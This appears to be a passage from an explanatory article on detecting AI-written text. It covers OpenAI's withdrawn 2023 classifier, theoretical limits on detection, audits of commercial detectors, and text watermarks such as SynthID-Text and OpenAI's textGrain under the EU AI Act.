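The Decoder also connected the note with the White House commitments, and the shared wording leaves little doubt that they were linked. But the commitments did not cover text or require anyone to shut down a detector, so they don't explain why OpenAI closed the tool. They do explain the note's promise on audio and visual content, and perhaps why OpenAI updated an old post that week.

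Many readers were more interested in what the withdrawal implied for every other detector than in OpenAI's motives. Futurism (2023) summed up its view as "If they can't do it, nobody can." Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW Sydney, made the same argument in a tweet that Times Higher Education quoted. He reasoned that OpenAI knew its models' weights and safeguards, so if it had given up on detecting their text, there was "probably no hope for outsiders like Turnitin".

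## Whether the failure shows that AI text cannot be detected

Futurism and Walsh took the withdrawal as evidence that AI detectors in general do not work, and OpenAI soon came close to agreeing. In advice for teachers published at the end of August 2023, OpenAI answered the question of whether AI detectors work with "In short, no". It reported that a detector it had tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-written, and warned that students could evade detection with small edits. MIT's Sloan School of Management cited the closure of OpenAI's tool in a guide for its teachers titled *AI Detectors Don't Work. Here's What to Do Instead*.

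The strongest argument for distrusting all such tools is practical, and it holds even if detection is possible. A teacher usually has a single essay, by a student whose style may be unlike anything in the detector's tests, and a wrong accusation can do lasting harm. OpenAI could generate as much ChatGPT text as it wanted and still failed to build a tool good enough for judging such essays.

The failure may instead have been specific to this classifier. Jabarian and Imas, both of the University of Chicago, dismiss earlier independent tests as out of date and limited to tools with "antiquated techniques". As an example, they cite the study by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, which tested OpenAI's classifier. One argument for their view is that the classifier was a free preview trained on a narrow set of human-written texts, whereas companies that sell detectors have a strong reason to keep improving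 them.

Others concluded that AI companies should mark text as they generate it. The law firm Cravath (2023) cited the classifier's low accuracy in an explainer on watermarking. Fairoze, Garg and Jha, who designed a watermark that anyone can check, argue that detectors that rely only on the text will make more errors as models improve, because AI companies build their models to produce realistic text. Qi Long, a watermark researcher interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton, said that traditional tools "just can't keep up".

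### What one failure can prove

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), by Sadasivan and colleagues at the University of Maryland, gives the best-known argument that detection must eventually fail. The argument uses total variation distance (TV), which measures how far apart two distributions are. For any collection of texts, there is some chance that an AI text falls into it and some chance that a human text does. TV is the largest difference between these two chances across all possible collections. It is 0 if AI and human writing have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap.

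The texts that a detector flags are one such collection, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If the false positive rate is 10% and TV is 0.3, the true positive rate cannot be above 40%. AUC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, and averaging the highest values that TV allows gives the limit:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.1, even the best possible detector has an AUC of at most 0.595, where 0.5 is random guessing. The limit rises to 0.875 at a TV of 0.5 and to 0.995 at 0.9. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV falls as models get better at imitating people, which would bring every detector closer to guessing.

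The formula can also be used to calculate a minimum TV from a known AUC. The classifier's AUC of 0.66 on OpenAI's challenge set implies a TV of at least about 0.18 between the AI and human texts in that set. The labels give a slightly higher minimum of 0.24, because the classifier rated 54% of the AI texts and 30% of the human ones "possibly" or "likely" AI-generated.

Both figures are minimums, and a bad detector can score 0.66 on texts that a better one would separate perfectly. The classifier's failure therefore doesn't show how well other detectors could perform. Proving that detection is impossible would require a maximum for TV, which can't be derived from failed detectors, however many are tested.

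The total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text also depends on which models and which people wrote the texts, and on whether anyone edited them. On the validation set, the same classifier's AUC of 0.97 implies a TV of at least 0.76.

Chakraborty and colleagues, also at Maryland, replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the limit applies to one sample at a time. Small differences add up over a longer text or several texts from the same source, so enough samples will separate human from AI text unless their distributions are identical. The amount needed grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions. If a new model halves that distance, a detector needs about four times as much text.

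This reply, like the Middlebury researchers' argument about accounts with many posts, is of little help to a teacher. The calculation assumes independent samples, but one person's essays share a style. If a student's ordinary prose resembles AI writing, checking more essays would only strengthen a false accusation.

People can evidently find differences between human and AI writing that the 2023 classifier missed. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often used AI for writing to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or by AI, and the group's majority vote was wrong about only one.

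### Later detectors

Jabarian and Imas tested whether software could do as well. They took 1,992 human passages from public collections of news, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews, all written before 2020, so no chatbot could have produced them. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart to every passage, matched in content and length. Three commercial detectors and one free one scored the results.

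For the error rates in the table's "tuned" columns, the researchers chose the threshold that worked best for each detector in each genre. The ranges cover the different genres and models. The other columns use a threshold of 0.5 throughout and combine all genres.

| Detector | Human texts flagged (tuned) | AI texts missed (tuned) | Human texts flagged (0.5) | AI texts missed (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
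| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa baseline | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

Tuning overstates the detectors' accuracy because the researchers fitted the thresholds to the same texts they tested. The effect is largest for Originality.ai, which separated human and AI text almost perfectly but missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages at a threshold of 0.5. Pangram did well with or without tuning. At 0.5, it flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, which would be unlikely if its true false positive rate on such texts were above about 0.15%. On human writing, at least, that is close to the accuracy OpenAI had asked for in 2019.

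The free baseline is a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on GPT-2's output, a description that fits the smaller version of OpenAI's 2019 detector. Its 95% false positive rate looks wrong, because that detector flagged less than 7% of human texts at the same threshold in the RAID benchmark. The detector produces one score for "real" and another for "fake", and the researchers may have used the wrong one. If so, the baseline flagged about 5% of the human passages and less than 2% of the AI ones, which would still make it useless on these models.

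These results are good evidence that the 2023 classifier's weakness was not a limit of AI text detection in general. They also count against the forecast that detection would get harder as models grew, since all four models were far more capable than GPT-2 and the best detectors still recognised their text. Detector companies can retrain their detectors on each new model, and OpenAI's forecast that detectors would fall behind did not rule this out.

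The audit is weaker evidence that detectors are reliable in schools, because it included no student essays, no group of English learners, and no texts written jointly by a person and an AI. The human passages came from public datasets, so the detectors may have been trained on some of them, which would make their false positive rates look too low.

Jabarian and Imas tested deliberate evasion by running every AI passage through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites AI text to look human. Pangram still detected nearly all of the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% on restaurant reviews of fewer than 50 words.

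The researchers don't expect this ranking to last, and call for regular public audits, like stress tests for banks. Newer models have since replaced all four they used.

### The watermark that OpenAI held back

A watermark makes AI text detectable without the need to recognise an AI's style. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the usual method. A secret key and the preceding words determine a number for each possible next word, and the program slightly favours words with high numbers. A detector with the key recomputes the numbers for a finished text and checks whether they are higher than chance would explain.

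Human writers don't know the key, so the numbers for their words are effectively random, whether the writer is a novelist or a twelve-year-old learning English. The makers can therefore calculate a false positive rate without collecting a fair sample of all human writing. This is the strongest argument for marking text, because the 2023 classifier depended on such a sample.

OpenAI already had a watermark when it withdrew the classifier. Willison (2024), summarising an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report, wrote that the company had had working prototypes for a couple of years. Walsh was therefore wrong to infer that OpenAI had given up on detecting its own text.

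OpenAI had commercial reasons to hesitate. The Journal also reported that nearly 30% of ChatGPT's users told the company they would use ChatGPT less if it added a watermark and a rival didn't. However, a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one.

OpenAI gave other reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It had prioritised audio and images because of their greater risks. According to The Decoder (2024), OpenAI said that the text watermark survived local paraphrasing but not translation, rewriting by another model, or having a special character inserted between words and then deleting it. The company called evasion "trivial". It also worried that a watermark would stigmatise non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English, and that even a low false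 positive rate would produce many errors in a large volume of text.

### textGrain and the EU's marking duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI companies to mark generated content so that machines can detect it. Information Age reports an exception for very short text. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026).

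Google has marked Gemini's text with a watermark called SynthID-Text since 2024, and Anthropic adopted a version of it for new Claude models in August 2026. OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. It still called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

OpenAI said it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU "over the coming weeks". Developers anywhere who build on its models could turn the watermark on immediately. Hamamoto, who checked the public record again on 6 November, could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual ChatGPT users. OpenAI has not said whether it will watermark text by default outside the EU.

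Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, explain how textGrain differs from an earlier watermarking method by Aaronson, who also signed the classifier's announcement. In Aaronson's scheme the key fully determines each word, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer. textGrain leaves some of the choice to chance. It divides the vocabulary into groups and uses the key to give each group a random number in each of several columns. At every step the program picks a column and shifts probability towards the groups with high numbers in it. The shift can be larger when the model is less certain about the next word. Averaged over the columns, each word's probability is unchanged.

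A watermark of this kind depends on the model having a choice of words. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's tests at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where wording can vary less.

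Hamamoto cites press reports that replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to about 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

The drop is probably so steep, even though three quarters of the words remain, because each word's number depends on the words before it, so replacing one word also changes the numbers of the words that follow. Suppose each number depends on the word itself and the two before it. If someone replaces a random quarter of the words, all three are unchanged in only 0.75³, or 42%, of positions.

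Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that heavy editing harms textGrain more than Aaronson's scheme whenever the model assigns a fairly high probability to one next word. Suppose the most likely word had a probability of about 90% at each step of a 10,000-token text. Ignoring constant factors, their formulas imply that textGrain needs about 10% of the text to keep a readable watermark, compared with about 3% for Aaronson's scheme. They attribute the difference to textGrain's fixed number of columns, not to the randomness it preserves. These results concern very long texts in a mathematical model, so they don't predict how often OpenAI's detector will miss an edited essay.

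### Comparing textGrain with the classifier

The classifier's 26% detection rate, with a 9% false positive rate, is not directly comparable with textGrain's 80%, because OpenAI measured different things. The classifier had to recognise text from many companies' models in a deliberately difficult test set. textGrain's figure is the share it detected of passages that OpenAI had itself marked, on a subject that suits watermarking. If only half of the AI-written essays in a school came from marked systems, textGrain would find at most about 40% of them, assuming the essays were short and unedited.

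The false positive rates were also arrived at differently. The classifier's 9% came from human texts that were unusually hard for it, whereas the 1% is a target OpenAI set when choosing the threshold.

A positive result from the watermark detector is still much stronger evidence that a text is watermarked than a positive result from the classifier was that AI wrote it. In a batch of 1,000 short essays, 100 of them watermarked and unedited, the detector would correctly flag about 80 and wrongly flag about 9. Around 90% of its flags would be right, compared with 24% of the classifier's if AI wrote 100 of the 1,000 essays. If students had replaced a quarter of the words in every watermarked essay, the detector would flag only 17 of them, along with the same 9 unmarked essays.

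A flag shows only that the text carries OpenAI's mark. It would not show who wrote the text or how much a person had edited it (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). Axios reported a similar limit for Claude, whose watermark can appear in human writing that someone used Claude only to proofread or translate. A student who writes an essay in imperfect English and asks ChatGPT to correct it could therefore hand in a marked text. The watermark removes the risk that plain wording alone is mistaken for AI, but non-native speakers are still at risk of being flagged because they have more reason to ask for such help.

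People can avoid a watermark by using a model that doesn't add one, including any open model whose software they control, or by having another program rewrite the text. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) worked out, for under $50, enough of some watermarks' secret rules to remove the mark or forge it in other text. A forged mark could put an innocent writer under suspicion. Brookings concluded that watermarks can realistically identify most text from popular models but are of limited use when the stakes are high.

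OpenAI has kept the textGrain detector off the public web, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply for access, and they learn only whether the tool finds a watermark. In 2023 OpenAI opened the classifier to anyone with a free account, even though the risks of missing AI text and of false positives were greater. It still offers the public a checker for images and audio, described in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

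Restricting access to the detector makes hasty accusations less likely, but leaves outsiders dependent on OpenAI's own figures. Rijo notes that OpenAI said textGrain "matched or exceeded" the alternatives it tested, including SynthID, but published no numbers for the comparison. OpenAI does plan to release the technology as open source.

Nemecek and colleagues had raised the same objection to Google's and Anthropic's watermarks a month earlier. They ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models and found that it affected prose no more than changing the random seed did, but that its detector did little better than guessing on computer code. These results do not show how any company's private settings perform. The researchers want companies to release matched texts with and without the watermark and to let accredited auditors test the detectors.
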